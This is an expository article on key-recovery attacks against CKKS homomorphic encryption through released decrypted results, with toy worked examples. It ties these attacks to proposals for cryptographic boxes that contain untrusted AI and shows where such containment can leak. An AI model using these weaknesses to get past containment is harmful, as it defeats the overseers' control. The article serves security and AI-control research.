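# Recovering the secret key from released results of homomorphic computation

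## Homomorphic encryption, its noise, and the boxed program

Homomorphic encryption permits computation on encrypted data. Anyone can add and multiply ciphertexts using public material and get an encryption of the result, without holding the decryption key. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk or messages in transit, but people usually decrypt data before computing on it, so a rented cloud machine needs the key (Leroy, 2025). In 2009, Craig Gentry gave the first homomorphic construction that handles arbitrary computations.

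Someone still has to decrypt the result, and often others see it too. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that for CKKS, a scheme popular in machine learning, these decrypted results can be enough to compute the secret key, in practice within seconds. The cause is noise, a small random error that every ciphertext in this family of schemes contains and that decryption does not always remove.

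Some proposals for confining dangerous software also use homomorphic encryption. Because a program is data, a machine can run an encrypted program without the machine's operator learning anything about what the program does. Some writers on AI safety have suggested running untrusted AI systems this way and decrypting only selected outputs. Such a box also releases results, which are computed by the untrusted program.

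### Four algorithms, three keys

A homomorphic scheme consists of four algorithms. Key generation produces a secret key, a public key and an evaluation key. Encryption takes the public key, a message and fresh randomness, and outputs a ciphertext. Evaluation takes the evaluation key, a description of a computation and some ciphertexts, and outputs a ciphertext that encrypts the result. Decryption takes the secret key and a ciphertext and returns the message.

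Only the key holder has the secret key. The other two keys can be given to anyone, including the evaluator, the machine that does the computing. Li and Micciancio's definition also requires that the work needed to decrypt hardly grow with the size of the computation. Without this condition, an evaluator could return the original ciphertexts with a description of what to compute and leave all the work to the key holder.

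### A ciphertext in small numbers

The schemes in common use (CKKS, BFV, BGV and TFHE) all rest on a problem called Learning With Errors, or LWE. The secret key is a vector s of whole numbers. To encrypt a message m, one picks a random vector a and a small random error e, and computes

b = a·s + Δm + e (mod q).

The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). The modulus q is the number at which all arithmetic wraps around, and Δ is a scaling factor that lifts the message above the noise. (BGV puts the noise above the message instead, which changes the bookkeeping but not the principle.)

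Let q = 1000, so only the last three digits of any number count, and Δ = 100, so messages are the digits 0 to 9. Let the secret key be s = (2, 5). To encrypt 4, choose a = (417, 268) at random and an error of 3. Then a·s = 834 + 1340 = 2174, which reduces to 174, and b = 174 + 400 + 3 = 577. The key holder decrypts by computing b − a·s = 577 − 174 = 403. The nearest multiple of 100 is 400, so the message is 4 and the remaining 3 is the noise.

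The noise of 3 protects the key. Suppose an attacker knows that the ciphertext encrypts 4. Without noise, the ciphertext would give an exact linear equation in the two entries of s. A second ciphertext with a known message would give another, and the attacker could then solve for the key with school algebra. With noise, each equation holds only up to a small unknown error. For keys with hundreds or thousands of entries, nobody knows an efficient way to solve such a system, however many equations the attacker collects.

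The example used the secret key to encrypt, which a stranger could not do. In the public-key version that Li and Micciancio describe, the public key is an LWE encryption of zero. The sender multiplies it by a small random u, adds two more small errors e₀ and e₁, and adds the message. Unrounded decryption returns the message plus u·e − s·e₀ + e₁, where e is the error from key generation. Every factor is small, so the total error is small, but the term s·e₀ contains the secret key s. Most practical schemes replace the vectors with polynomials so that one ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers.

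### How computation makes the noise grow

Addition increases the noise only slightly. Suppose a second ciphertext, ((905, 131), 670), encrypts 2 with noise 5. Adding the two ciphertexts entry by entry gives ((322, 399), 247). Decryption computes 247 − 639, which is 608 modulo 1000. This represents the message 6 with noise 8, which is just the sum of the two errors.

Multiplication is another matter. Before rounding, each ciphertext decrypts to a value Δm + e. The product of two such values, divided by Δ to return it to the right scale, is

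Δ·m₁m₂ + (m₁e₂ + m₂e₁) + e₁e₂/Δ,

so each message magnifies the other ciphertext's noise. In the example, 403 × 205 / 100 comes to about 826. The message is 8, as it should be, but the noise is now 26. Multiply once more, by an encryption of 1 with noise 5, and the value is 826 × 105 / 100, about 867. The nearest multiple of 100 is 900 and decryption returns 9. This is a decryption failure, and it happens once the noise exceeds half of Δ. The formula also has the messages in it, which means that the noise in a result depends on the data that went into the computation as well as on chance.

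The evaluator cannot see 403 or 205 and has to form the product from the ciphertexts alone. Decryption computes b − a·s, which is linear in s. Multiplying two such expressions produces a term in s², which ordinary decryption cannot handle. The evaluation key contains an encryption of s² under s, which the evaluator uses to replace the s² term with one linear in s. This adds some noise. In Li and Micciancio's method, key generation scales s² up by a large factor p and the evaluator later divides by p, which also shrinks the added noise. The evaluation key is public, and it contains an encryption of a function of the secret key.

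Growing noise limits how many multiplications an evaluator can do in sequence. Larger values of q and Δ allow more, but the Δ required typically grows exponentially or worse with the number of successive multiplications. Gentry's solution was bootstrapping. The key holder publishes an encryption of the secret key as part of the evaluation key. The evaluator then runs the decryption algorithm under encryption, with the noisy ciphertext and the encrypted key as inputs, and obtains a new encryption of the same message. The rounding step in decryption removes the old noise, so the new ciphertext contains only the noise that bootstrapping produced. If that noise is low enough to allow at least one more operation before the next bootstrapping, computation can continue without limit.

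Li and Micciancio call bootstrapping the main bottleneck for general computation on encrypted data, and scheme designers work hard to avoid it. If the noise has already passed the threshold, bootstrapping cannot correct the error, and the evaluator gets a low-noise encryption of the wrong message.

### Exact and approximate decryption

BFV, BGV and TFHE are exact schemes. Their decryption removes the noise, so 826 in the example comes back as 8. CKKS is an approximate scheme, which divides by Δ and returns 8.26.

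This choice was deliberate and, on its own terms, reasonable. Measurements and statistical estimates contain errors even before encryption, and an application that tolerates those can tolerate a little more. With realistic parameters, Δ is vastly larger than the noise, so the error appears only many places after the decimal point. In exchange for this error, CKKS does without the large scaling factor that exact rounding needs. Its noise grows more slowly, so an evaluator can go much deeper into a computation before bootstrapping, or skip bootstrapping altogether. Bootstrapping also differs slightly in CKKS, because it leaves the noise in place and restores the room in the modulus that repeated multiplications have used up. The scheme was published in 2017 and later added to the main open-source libraries, including Microsoft's SEAL and IBM's HElib. Developers have used it for logistic regression,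 neural networks and text classification.

A reader who already knows that the right answer is 8 learns nothing when an exact scheme returns 8. If CKKS returns 8.26, the same reader can subtract 8 to obtain the noise, the only other quantity needed to write an exact equation for the key. CKKS satisfies IND-CPA, the standard guarantee that ciphertexts reveal nothing to an attacker who may encrypt messages of its choice, but this guarantee does not cover decrypted results. Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger guarantee, IND-CPA-D, that covers them.

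### Christiano's box

Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, asked how to get useful work from an AI system that might do enormous damage if it could act on the world at all. He doubted that removing its network connection and screen would be enough, because a running computer gives off heat and electromagnetic radiation, and he thought it hard to say what a superintelligence could do with such a channel.

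Christiano's answer was to encrypt the AI and run it homomorphically. The evaluator runs a fixed interpreter whose encrypted input includes the AI's code, and learns only the code's length and how many steps it ran. After a set time, the evaluator destroys the AI and homomorphically runs a checking program, which Christiano calls the arbiter, on the AI's encrypted output. The key holder then decrypts one bit, the arbiter's verdict. If it is negative, nothing further happens.

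In Christiano's example, the AI's task is to write a second AI that is provably safe. If the verdict is positive, the evaluator runs this second AI, again under encryption, and the key holder decrypts only the message it produces.

The argument for safety is that if the encrypted AI had an effect on its surroundings that somebody could detect by computation, that person could tell its encrypted run from that of a harmless program, which would break the encryption. So if the scheme is secure and the machine is well away from the secret key, the run has, in Christiano's words, "no computationally detectable effect on the rest of the world."

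Much of the discussion under the post criticized the checker. One commenter thought it very unlikely that people would learn to verify a finished AI from a hostile designer before they could build a safe one directly. Christiano agreed that the test, not the quarantine, was the weak point, and he added a more modest use to the post, in which the AI is given only problems with a unique answer that a machine can verify. He conceded that when several answers would pass, the AI can still influence people by choosing which one to give.

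Another objection was that the key holder might decrypt a rejected output out of curiosity. Christiano accepted this too, and suggested destroying the original key and leaving a restricted one that decrypts only approved outputs. He did not say how to construct such a key.

These objections concern what the output contains and who may open it. Christiano also worried that computing with the secret key might leak the key through radiation. In the post, he did not consider that noise in the decrypted value could also reveal the key. There was less reason to in 2010, seven years before CKKS. His proof covers everything up to decryption, but not the key holder's decision to publish the result.

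### Terrisse's version

Terrisse (2023), in *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, uses the term "malign computation problem" for the task of running a program, however dangerous, without being harmed by it. Terrisse treats extracting a safe AI from an unsafe one as only one possible use of a box. Terrisse also describes running such programs without obtaining any information about their outputs, in which case the box would release nothing.

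The 2023 plan relied on a quantum encryption scheme in which Terrisse later found a flaw. A sequel, *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Terrisse, 2026), states the aim more strictly, requiring that nobody involved in running the program learn anything about it, even with unlimited computing power. Encryption based on LWE cannot meet that standard because the ciphertext contains the program, hidden only by the difficulty of a mathematical problem. Terrisse therefore turned to secure multi-party computation, in which at least three machines each hold a random-looking share of the program and compute on the shares together. This removes the LWE noise and is far faster. Terrisse's demonstration, a grid of Conway's Game of Life, ran about three times slower than the same grid without protection.

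This approach assumes that the machines do not pool their shares or leak them to one another, and Terrisse recommends placing them at least a kilometre apart. Homomorphic encryption needs only one machine but requires much more computation. A 2024 essay, *FHE Can't Save Us*, estimates the overhead at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times ordinary computation, though this was not measured on a large model. Commercial services that shield users' inputs to large models still rely mainly on protected hardware, according to *Meeting in the Middle* (Magri, Marsh and Gebheim, 2026). *SoK* (Xue, Xin and colleagues, 2025) called it unclear whether existing homomorphic methods could support the full range of AI computation.

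### Who sees what in a round

Li and Micciancio give an everyday example of this arrangement. Several hospitals encrypt their patients' records and upload them to a cloud service. An investigator asks for a statistic, the service computes it on the ciphertexts, a third party with the secret key decrypts it, and the investigator reads the number. The box has the same structure, plus an untrusted program.

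| Party | What it holds | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed program | Its own state, in encrypted form | The inputs that people choose to give it |
| Evaluator | Public key, evaluation key, and the transcript (every ciphertext it has held or produced) | Ciphertexts, their sizes, the number of steps |
| Key holder | Secret key | The ciphertexts it agrees to decrypt, and their values |
| Reader of results | No secret material | The released values |

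A round begins when somebody encrypts an input under the public key and hands it to the evaluator. The evaluator runs the program on it for an agreed number of steps, runs the checker on the program's output, and passes a ciphertext to the key holder. The key holder decrypts it and releases either the value or a refusal to the reader.

Christiano's box calls for at most two decryptions, the verdict and one message, and by then the original AI no longer exists. Continuing work from a boxed program requires more rounds. The reader uses each result to write the next input. The program's encrypted state carries over, so its output in the tenth round can depend on everything it received in the previous nine, including earlier results if the reader passed them back. Unless the key holder changes keys, every result is decrypted with the same secret vector s.

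The parties may also overlap or share their records. A reader who has only the number 8.26 can work out the noise but cannot write the equation, which also needs the ciphertext (a, b). The evaluator has the ciphertext but not the noise. Someone who reads the results and also has the transcript has both. An analysis of each release must therefore establish what anyone can learn from it about the key, and which parties could learn it.

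## The security game in which results are released

Cryptographers define security with a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger, who stands in for all the honest parties, creates the keys and flips a coin. The attacker may ask the challenger for certain things and must then guess how the coin fell. A scheme is secure under this definition if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance. The guarantee covers only what the game lets the attacker see, which in the usual game, IND-CPA, does not include any decrypted results.

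### IND-CPA

IND-CPA stands for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. The challenger generates the three keys and gives the attacker the public key and the evaluation key. The attacker picks two messages of equal length, left and right. The challenger encrypts one of them, depending on the coin, and gives the attacker the ciphertext. The attacker then guesses which message the challenger encrypted.

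The attacker's advantage is the probability that it answers "right" when the coin flip selected right, minus the probability that it answers "right" when the coin flip selected left. An attacker that guesses blindly has advantage 0, and one that always answers correctly has advantage 1. An attacker with advantage A wins the game with probability 1/2 + A/2. A scheme is IND-CPA secure if every efficient attacker's advantage is negligible. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/κ, 1/κ² or any other fixed power of 1/κ as the security parameter κ (which sets the size of the keys) grows.

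The attacker chooses the messages because real attackers often know much about the data or can influence it. The attacker also has the evaluation key, so it can compute on ciphertexts without help.

### Adding results to the game

Li and Micciancio pointed out that someone who only watches a homomorphic system may also know, or even have chosen, the computation the evaluator runs, and may see the decrypted result. Their game, IND-CPA-D, allows for both.

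The game must restrict which ciphertexts the attacker can have decrypted, because it could otherwise submit the challenge ciphertext and learn the value of the coin. The challenger therefore keeps a table in which each row holds a left message m₀, a right message m₁ and one ciphertext. The attacker works with the table through three kinds of request, called oracles.

The attacker sends a pair of messages (m₀, m₁) to the encryption oracle. The challenger encrypts the left or the right message according to the coin, returns the ciphertext, and records both messages and the ciphertext as a new row. The attacker can make many such queries, but the coin stays the same throughout.

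The attacker sends the evaluation oracle a function g and the numbers of some existing rows. The challenger evaluates g homomorphically on the ciphertexts in those rows. It also computes g in the clear, once on the left messages and once on the right ones. It then adds a row containing the two plaintext results and the new ciphertext, and sends the ciphertext to the attacker.

The attacker sends a row number to the decryption oracle. If m₀ = m₁ in that row, the challenger decrypts the ciphertext and returns the value. Otherwise, it returns an error symbol.

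A short game might produce this table (the ciphertext column is left out):

| Row | Request | m₀ | m₁ | Will the challenger decrypt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Encrypt a pair | 2 | 5 | No |
| 2 | Encrypt a pair | 5 | 2 | No |
| 3 | Add rows 1 and 2 | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| 4 | Multiply row 1 by itself | 4 | 25 | No |

Decrypting row 4 would reveal the coin under any scheme, so winning that way would prove nothing about the encryption. In row 3, the attacker already knows that the sum is 7, so if the decrypted value helps it guess the coin, the scheme has leaked information.

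In the hospital example from the previous section, the rule means that if two different sets of patient records have the same average blood pressure, releasing the average should not help anyone tell which set the hospitals uploaded. For Christiano's box, g is the public interpreter and the program's code is one of the encrypted messages. Two programs that would produce the same released outputs should therefore remain indistinguishable after the release.

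The game returns the actual decryption of the ciphertext, including noise and mistakes, although it tests for permission using the ideal values in the table. Brzuska, Canard and colleagues stress this point in *Relations Among New CCA Security Notions for Approximate FHE*, because the attacker could have computed the table value itself and can learn something new only from the difference between that value and the actual decryption.

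The attacker submits row numbers, not ciphertexts of its own making, so the challenger decrypts only ciphertexts produced by honest encryption and evaluation. Security against attackers who alter ciphertexts requires stronger definitions.

Some cryptographers doubted that the new game mattered much in practice, asking why a client would publish the output of a confidential computation. Stehlé (2024), in *Attacks Against the CPA-D Security of Exact FHE Schemes*, answers with two cases in which information gets out anyway. A client who receives a strange result may ask the server to run the computation again, and when several clients share a key and decrypt jointly, all of them see the result. The hospitals and the box are clearer cases, because their purpose is to release results.

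### Recovering the key, and counting decryptions

*Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (Li, Micciancio and colleagues, 2022) also uses a game called key recovery with decryption, or KR-D, in which the attacker must output the secret key at the end instead of guessing a coin. The attacker has the same three oracles but submits only pairs of identical messages, (m, m), so the challenger will decrypt every row.

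An attacker who can win KR-D can also win IND-CPA-D. After recovering the key, the attacker submits two different messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and decrypts it. The reverse does not hold. If a sound scheme were modified to attach each unencrypted message to its ciphertext, it would protect no message but still pass KR-D, because knowing the messages does not help anyone find the key. For this reason, Li and colleagues use KR-D only to show how badly a scheme fails. Stopping one key-recovery attack does not show that a scheme keeps its messages secret.

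Li and Micciancio also defined a version that limits the attacker's requests. A scheme is (q, ℓ)-IND-CPA-D secure if it withstands every efficient attacker that makes at most q decryption requests and at most ℓ encryption and evaluation requests in total. IND-CPA is the case q = 0, ℓ = 1. When only decryption requests are limited, the notion is called q-IND-CPA-D, which fits a key holder who replaces the key after every q decrypted results.

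The second limit also matters. In ordinary public-key encryption, a scheme that protects one message also protects many. For approximate schemes, Li and Micciancio could not say whether security against ℓ requests implies security against ℓ + 1. Brzuska and colleagues later settled a closely related question. They proved that when decryption can be inexact, resisting attackers who may submit many pairs of differing messages is strictly harder than resisting attackers who may submit only one.

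### Why exact schemes seemed safe

Li and Micciancio's Lemma 1 states that an exact scheme is IND-CPA-D secure if and only if it is IND-CPA secure. IND-CPA-D security immediately implies IND-CPA security, since an attacker in the IND-CPA-D game can make a single encryption request and ignore the other oracles. The proof of the converse depends on decryption being correct.

Suppose an attacker wins IND-CPA-D against an exact scheme. The proof uses it to build an attacker against IND-CPA, called the simulator, which acts as the challenger for the original attacker but does not have the secret key.

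The simulator handles encryption requests by choosing a position i in the sequence of rows. It encrypts the right-hand message for requests before i and the left-hand message for requests after i. At position i, it forwards the pair of messages to the IND-CPA challenger and passes back the ciphertext it receives. Moving i from the first position to the last changes the original attacker's view from "all left" to "all right", one ciphertext at a time. An attacker who can tell those two views apart must be able to tell some two neighbouring views apart, and the simulator wins the IND-CPA game at the position where they differ.

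The simulator can answer evaluation requests because the evaluation key is public. For a decryption request, it looks in the table and returns m₀ if m₀ = m₁.

The proof needs exact decryption for this substitution, because the attacker cannot notice it as long as the real decryption would have returned the same value. The proof's final bound on the attacker's advantage is a sum of IND-CPA advantages, one for each position, plus a term for the chance that a substituted answer differs from the real decryption. If the attacker asks for q decryptions and each would have failed to return the table value with probability at most p, that last term is at most 2qp, with qp from the all-left game and qp from the all-right one. When p is negligible, so is this term. With CKKS, nearly every answer differs from the table value in its last digits, so p is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

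BFV, BGV and TFHE lie between these cases because their rate of rounding failure depends on the parameters. Stehlé notes that the equivalence survives imperfect decryption only if failures are extremely rare for every function and every input. He reported in 2024 that most or all libraries used failure probabilities between 2⁻¹⁵ and 2⁻⁵⁰, which their developers derived from heuristic estimates of the noise. A fixed rate of 2⁻⁴⁰ is not negligible in the sense the lemma requires. Engineers had a sensible reason to accept such rates, since smaller parameters run faster and one wrong answer in a trillion seldom troubles a user.

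A second gap is that the same paper's definition of correctness fixes the function before taking the probability over the randomness of encryption and evaluation. In the game, the attacker sees the ciphertexts before choosing the function, so it might find one that fails on those ciphertexts but would almost never fail on fresh ones. The substitution goes unnoticed only if failures are also negligible for functions chosen this way.

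### Winning from rare failures

The lemma does not settle whether a small failure rate helps an attacker or only complicates the proof. Stehlé, reporting joint work with Cheon, Choe, Passelègue and Suvanto, gives a general way to exploit it. The attacker looks for a function and two sets of inputs that give the same correct result but have different failure rates. It submits the two sets as left and right messages, has the function evaluated, and asks for the result. The challenger decrypts it because the correct results agree. A wrong value suggests that the challenger encrypted the inputs with the higher failure rate.

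AND and OR gates provide such a function. The attack uses a small computation on bits whose correct result is 0 but which outputs 1 with probability p. It also assumes that bootstrapping follows each gate, so that a failure becomes an ordinary encryption of the wrong bit, which later gates can use.

1. The attacker requests an encryption of the pair (0, 1). The ciphertext contains the coin.
2. It has the challenger run N copies of the fault-prone computation, each on fresh encryptions of inputs that are the same on both sides. Every result has the row entry (0, 0).
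3. It has all N results combined with OR. The row entry is still (0, 0), but the ciphertext contains a 1 if at least one copy failed. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or about Np when Np is small.
4. It has this ciphertext combined by AND with the one from step 1. Since 0 AND 0 and 1 AND 0 are both 0, the row entry is again (0, 0), and the challenger will decrypt it.
5. If the decrypted bit is 1, the attacker answers "right". If it is 0, the attacker answers "left".

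Without step 4, a failure would be no use for guessing the coin, because the copies ran on the same inputs whichever way the coin fell. The AND gate makes the failure visible on one side only. If the coin chose left, the gate multiplies any error by 0 and the attacker always answers correctly. If the coin chose right, the error passes through and the attacker is correct with probability Np. The average over both cases is

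½ · 1 + ½ · Np = ½ + Np/2.

(The OR gates and the final AND gate can fail too. A failure in the last gate is about equally likely on both sides and far rarer than Np, so it changes little.)

Stehlé gives an approximate failure rate p of 2⁻⁴⁰ for the default parameters of TFHE-rs, a library from Zama. With N = 2²⁰ copies, about a million, Np is 2⁻²⁰, so the attacker wins with probability ½ + 2⁻²¹, or roughly 0.5000005. If each copy takes a hundredth of a second, the computation takes about three hours on one processor core.

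Cryptographers judge even an advantage this small against the work needed to get it. Li and colleagues measure security in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the attacker's running time to its advantage, and they let the attacker decline to answer. If the attacker answers only when certain, its advantage in this measure is the probability that it answers. Here it answers only after seeing a 1, which happens in a fraction Np/2 of games. With running time counted in copies, the ratio is N/(Np/2) = 2/p, or 2⁴¹. The scheme therefore has at most about 41 bits of security in this game, while a common target is 128. The advantage grows in proportion to N until failures become likely. At N = 2⁴⁰ the attacker wins about 82 percent of the time. The work would take about 350 years on one core or a few days on fifty thousand cores.

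So any scheme that can run such a circuit needs a negligible failure probability to be IND-CPA-D secure. This attack recovers one encrypted bit, not the key. It needs only one decryption, because the OR gates combine all N trials into one result. Limiting the number of releases therefore does not limit how many trials the evaluator can combine in each one.

### Schemes that break at the next release

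If an exact scheme has a negligible probability of decryption failure, the versions of the game are equivalent. An IND-CPA secure scheme then stays secure for any feasible number of decryptions, requested in any order. The security of an approximate scheme can depend on the number and order of decryptions, which Li and Micciancio proved by constructing two deliberately flawed schemes.

The first scheme is safe for q decryptions and completely broken at q + 1, for any fixed q of at least 2. It changes only the decryption of a secure exact scheme. The key holder splits the secret key into q + 1 shares and adds one share to each decrypted result, encoded as a small number that looks like approximation error. The message modulo q + 1 determines which share is added.

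Let q = 2 and let the key be the four bits 1011. Two of the shares are random-looking strings, say 0110 and 1100. The third is the XOR of the key with both of them, 0001. (XOR compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ.) Any two of the shares look like random bits, so an attacker learns nothing about the key from two decryptions. An attacker who obtains encryptions of the messages 0, 1 and 2 and has all three decrypted can subtract each message from its decrypted result, collect the three shares, and XOR them to get 1011.

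The second scheme resists every attacker who must submit all requests in advance, after seeing only the public material, no matter how many decryptions they request. But an attacker who can wait for one answer before making the next request can break it with two encryptions and two decryptions. Decryption uses a secret scrambling function F that undoes itself, so F(F(x)) = x for every x. The key holder adds F(m) to the result when the message m is not 0, and F(s), the scrambled secret key, when m is 0.

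The attacker first asks for 0 to be encrypted and decrypted, and obtains t = F(s), which looks random and is useless on its own. It then asks for t to be encrypted and decrypted, and obtains t + F(t). Since F(t) = s, subtracting t gives the secret key s. An attacker who had to submit both messages at the start would have to guess t.

Li and Micciancio built both schemes only to separate the definitions, and nobody would deploy either. The schemes show that safety for q releases does not in general imply safety for q + 1, and that safety against a list of inputs fixed in advance does not in general imply safety when the attacker chooses each input after seeing earlier results. Proving either implication for a particular scheme requires analyzing how that scheme's noise behaves. The two schemes are not evidence that CKKS has a sudden threshold of this kind.

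When a computation runs in rounds, its security proof must cover both repeated releases and adaptively chosen inputs. The relevant q is the total number of releases over the key's lifetime, and a proof for a single release gives no guarantee for the hundredth. The inputs are adaptive even when nobody is hostile, because each one depends on earlier results. An evaluation team that runs a thousand inputs prepared in advance and finds no leak has tested only the weaker, non-adaptive property. A related notion, funcCPA, covers rounds in which the server hands part of a computation back to the client and receives the result re-encrypted. *On new variants of funcCPA security and related CCA-secure constructions* (Fontaine, Renard et al., 2025) studies variants of this notion.

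Brzuska and colleagues also distinguish releases made before the confidential data arrives from releases made after. In their weaker game, the challenger stops decrypting once the attacker has submitted its one pair of differing messages, while in the stronger game it continues. They show that the games differ with a scheme that is secure in the weaker game but not in the stronger one. The scheme secretly encrypts a slightly different number, for instance m + 1 in place of m. Before the confidential message arrives, decryptions show the attacker only how the scheme distorts messages it already knows. The attacker then submits the pair (0, 10) and has the resulting ciphertext multiplied by an encryption of 0. The product should be 0 for either message, so the challenger decrypts it. But the encryption of 0 contains a 1, and the other ciphertext contains 1 or 11, so the attacker reads 1 or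 11 and learns which message was encrypted. A key holder who tests releases on harmless data and then keeps releasing results after the confidential inputs arrive has moved from the weaker game to the stronger one.

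## How released CKKS results give away the secret key

An attacker in the IND-CPA-D game against unmodified CKKS can compute the secret key from a few decryptions, often just one, without waiting for a rare failure. The attacker can then decrypt every ciphertext under that key. Li and Micciancio worked out this attack and ran it against the main open-source libraries. The libraries implemented CKKS faithfully, so the attack exploits a weakness in the scheme rather than a programming error.

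### One subtraction

In a CKKS ciphertext (a, b), b = a·s + m + e (mod q), where m here stands for the message after scaling, and the released value is m + e. Anyone who has both the ciphertext and the released value can subtract the latter from b:

b − (m + e) = a·s (mod q).

The message and the noise cancel together, so this equation is exact, and the attacker knows everything in it except s. If the key has n entries, n such equations are usually enough to find it by Gaussian elimination, the systematic form of the school method for solving simultaneous equations.

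Let q = 97 and let the key be s = (5, 11). The attacker holds two ciphertexts and their released values:

| a | b | Released value | b minus released value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 2) | 58 | 1 | 57 |
| (3, 4) | 57 | −2 | 59 |

The last column gives two equations modulo 97:

7s₁ + 2s₂ = 57

3s₁ + 4s₂ = 59

Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second leaves 11s₁ = 55, so s₁ = 5. Then 2s₂ = 57 − 35 = 22, so s₂ = 11.

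Both ciphertexts encrypt 0, so the released values are pure noise. An exact scheme would have released 0 both times, leaving the attacker with 58 and 57 as the right-hand sides of the equations. Solving those equations gives (23, 94), which is not the key.

The attacker does not need to know the message. If the first ciphertext had encrypted 20, b would have been 78 and the released value 21, and the difference would still be 57. Keeping the inputs or the program secret therefore does not help.

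The attack doesn't require any computation either. In the most basic version, the attacker asks for an encryption of 0, has the evaluator apply the identity function (which returns its input unchanged), and asks for the decrypted result. A longer computation changes a, b and the noise, but it still produces a ciphertext of the same form, so the same subtraction works. The larger noise of public-key encryption also cancels. Christiano's arbiter, which checks the content of an output, would not stop this attack, because the attacker can use a correct and harmless output as well as any other.

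### Who has both the ciphertext and the result

The attack requires both the released value and the ciphertext it was decrypted from. In the hospital example, the cloud service already has that ciphertext and needs only the published average. An outsider who has copied the input ciphertexts and knows the computation can also reproduce the result's ciphertext with the public evaluation key, if evaluation uses no fresh randomness.

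A client who keeps every result private is safe from this attack. *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice* (Cheon, Hong and Kim, 2020) discusses which applications it affects. Li and Micciancio name vehicle networks in which an eavesdropper can get both the encrypted and the decrypted analytics. *Making CKKS More Secure*, from the OpenFHE library project, describes several data owners who encrypt their data under a common key to receive a model computed from all of it. An owner who has the model and also obtains its ciphertext, for instance from the traffic between the computing host and the key holder, may be able to recover the key and decrypt the other owners' data. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) mentions applications in which the server itself can obtain decrypted results through repeated interaction with the client.

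### One ciphertext can be enough

In the polynomial version of CKKS that the libraries use, the key s and the ciphertext parts a and b have N coefficients each, where N is a power of two. Multiplication can produce powers of X from Xᴺ upward, and the rule Xᴺ = −1 folds these back into the lower ones. Subtracting the released polynomial from b still gives

c = a·s (mod q),

but this one equation now contains N ordinary equations, one for each coefficient. If a has an inverse, the attacker multiplies by it and obtains the whole key, s = a⁻¹·c.

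The smallest interesting case is N = 2, where X² = −1. In this example, q is still 97 and the key is 5 + 11X. The attacker has a = 7 + 2X and b = 14 + 85X, and the released value is 1 − 2X.

1. Subtracting the released value from b gives c = 13 + 87X.
2. To invert a, note that (7 + 2X)(7 − 2X) = 49 − 4X² = 53. Since 53 × 11 = 583, which is 1 modulo 97, the inverse is 11(7 − 2X), or 77 + 75X.
3. The product (77 + 75X)(13 + 87X) reduces to 5 + 11X, which is the key.

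Whether a has an inverse depends on q. For a large prime q, almost every random a has one. HEAAN, the first CKKS library, used a power of two, for which the half of all polynomials whose coefficients add up to an even number have no inverse. When a has no inverse, the attacker gets partial information about the key from one ciphertext and completes it with others. Later libraries chose a prime or a product of distinct primes because this makes polynomial multiplication faster. Li and Micciancio proved that for these moduli the attacker can recover the key with high probability from one or more ciphertexts.

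Limiting the number of releases does not protect unmodified CKKS, since the first release may give away the key. The attacker can also tell whether the calculation worked, because CKKS keys normally have only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1, while a wrong solution looks like random numbers modulo q.

### Getting back to whole numbers

A CKKS user supplies a list of up to N/2 real or complex numbers, each in its own slot, and gets back a list of the same kind, normally without seeing the decrypted polynomial. The library encodes the list by finding a polynomial that takes these values at N/2 fixed points, multiplying it by the scaling factor Δ, and rounding every coefficient to an integer. To decode, it divides the decrypted polynomial by Δ and evaluates it at the same points.

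The attacker receives the decoded list and encodes it again with the same Δ to recover the polynomial that decryption produced, including its noise. Li and Micciancio filled all N/2 slots so that the attacker would have enough numbers to do this. An attacker who receives only a few of the slots cannot rebuild the polynomial this way.

Decoding and encoding both use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the re-encoded coefficients are slightly wrong. But the original coefficients, including their noise, were whole numbers, so if 4127 comes back as 4127.003, rounding restores it. Rounding recovers the entire polynomial as long as the error in every coefficient is below one half.

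If a single coefficient rounds the wrong way, the attacker recovers the wrong key. In the example with N = 2, suppose that re-encoding gives 2 − 2X instead of 1 − 2X. The attacker then computes the key as 25 + 33X, because multiplying by a⁻¹ turns an error of 1 in one coefficient into large errors in both.

Li and Micciancio bounded the rounding error in terms of the coefficient vector's length (the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients). For N = 2¹⁶ and double-precision arithmetic, the bound guarantees exact recovery up to a length of about 2⁴⁵. In their experiments, the attack worked until the length passed 2⁵², where double precision, with its 53 significant bits, has little room left for fractions.

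### When re-encoding comes close but misses

If the rounding error is too large, the attacker has only an approximate equation, as in LWE. Li and Micciancio's second theorem turns this case into a search problem on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. They build the lattice from a and q so that the true value of a·s corresponds to a lattice point close to a point the attacker can calculate. Finding that lattice point removes the rounding error, and the linear attack then recovers the key.

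Algorithms that run in polynomial time can find fairly close grid points, but the guarantee on how close gets exponentially worse as the dimension rises. The theorem accordingly promises success only if the length of the error is at most

2^(−N/2) · (q√N − h),

where h is the number of nonzero coefficients in the key. This is a severe condition. With the N = 2¹⁶ and q of about 2³⁵⁰ used in the experiments, the permitted error is roughly 2⁻³²⁴¹⁰, far smaller than the errors that made the linear attack fail.

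Li and Micciancio did not run the lattice attack, because existing lattice software could not handle such large dimensions. They still advise treating the settings where the linear attack failed as insecure, reasoning that the lattice attack takes polynomial time. The theorem does not prove this for their parameters, but the advice is sensible because floating-point error was not designed to hide anything. Its size depends on the library and the data, and better arithmetic can eliminate it.

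### The 2021 experiments

Li and Micciancio tested the linear attack on HEAAN 2.1, PALISADE 1.10.4, Microsoft's SEAL 3.5 and IBM's HElib 1.1.0 to see whether encoding, or some undocumented safeguard in the software, would interfere with it. They thought the idea itself was too simple to need a test. In each run, their program generated keys, encrypted random numbers, computed a function on the ciphertext, decrypted the result, re-encoded it and solved for the key. It then compared the solution with the real key.

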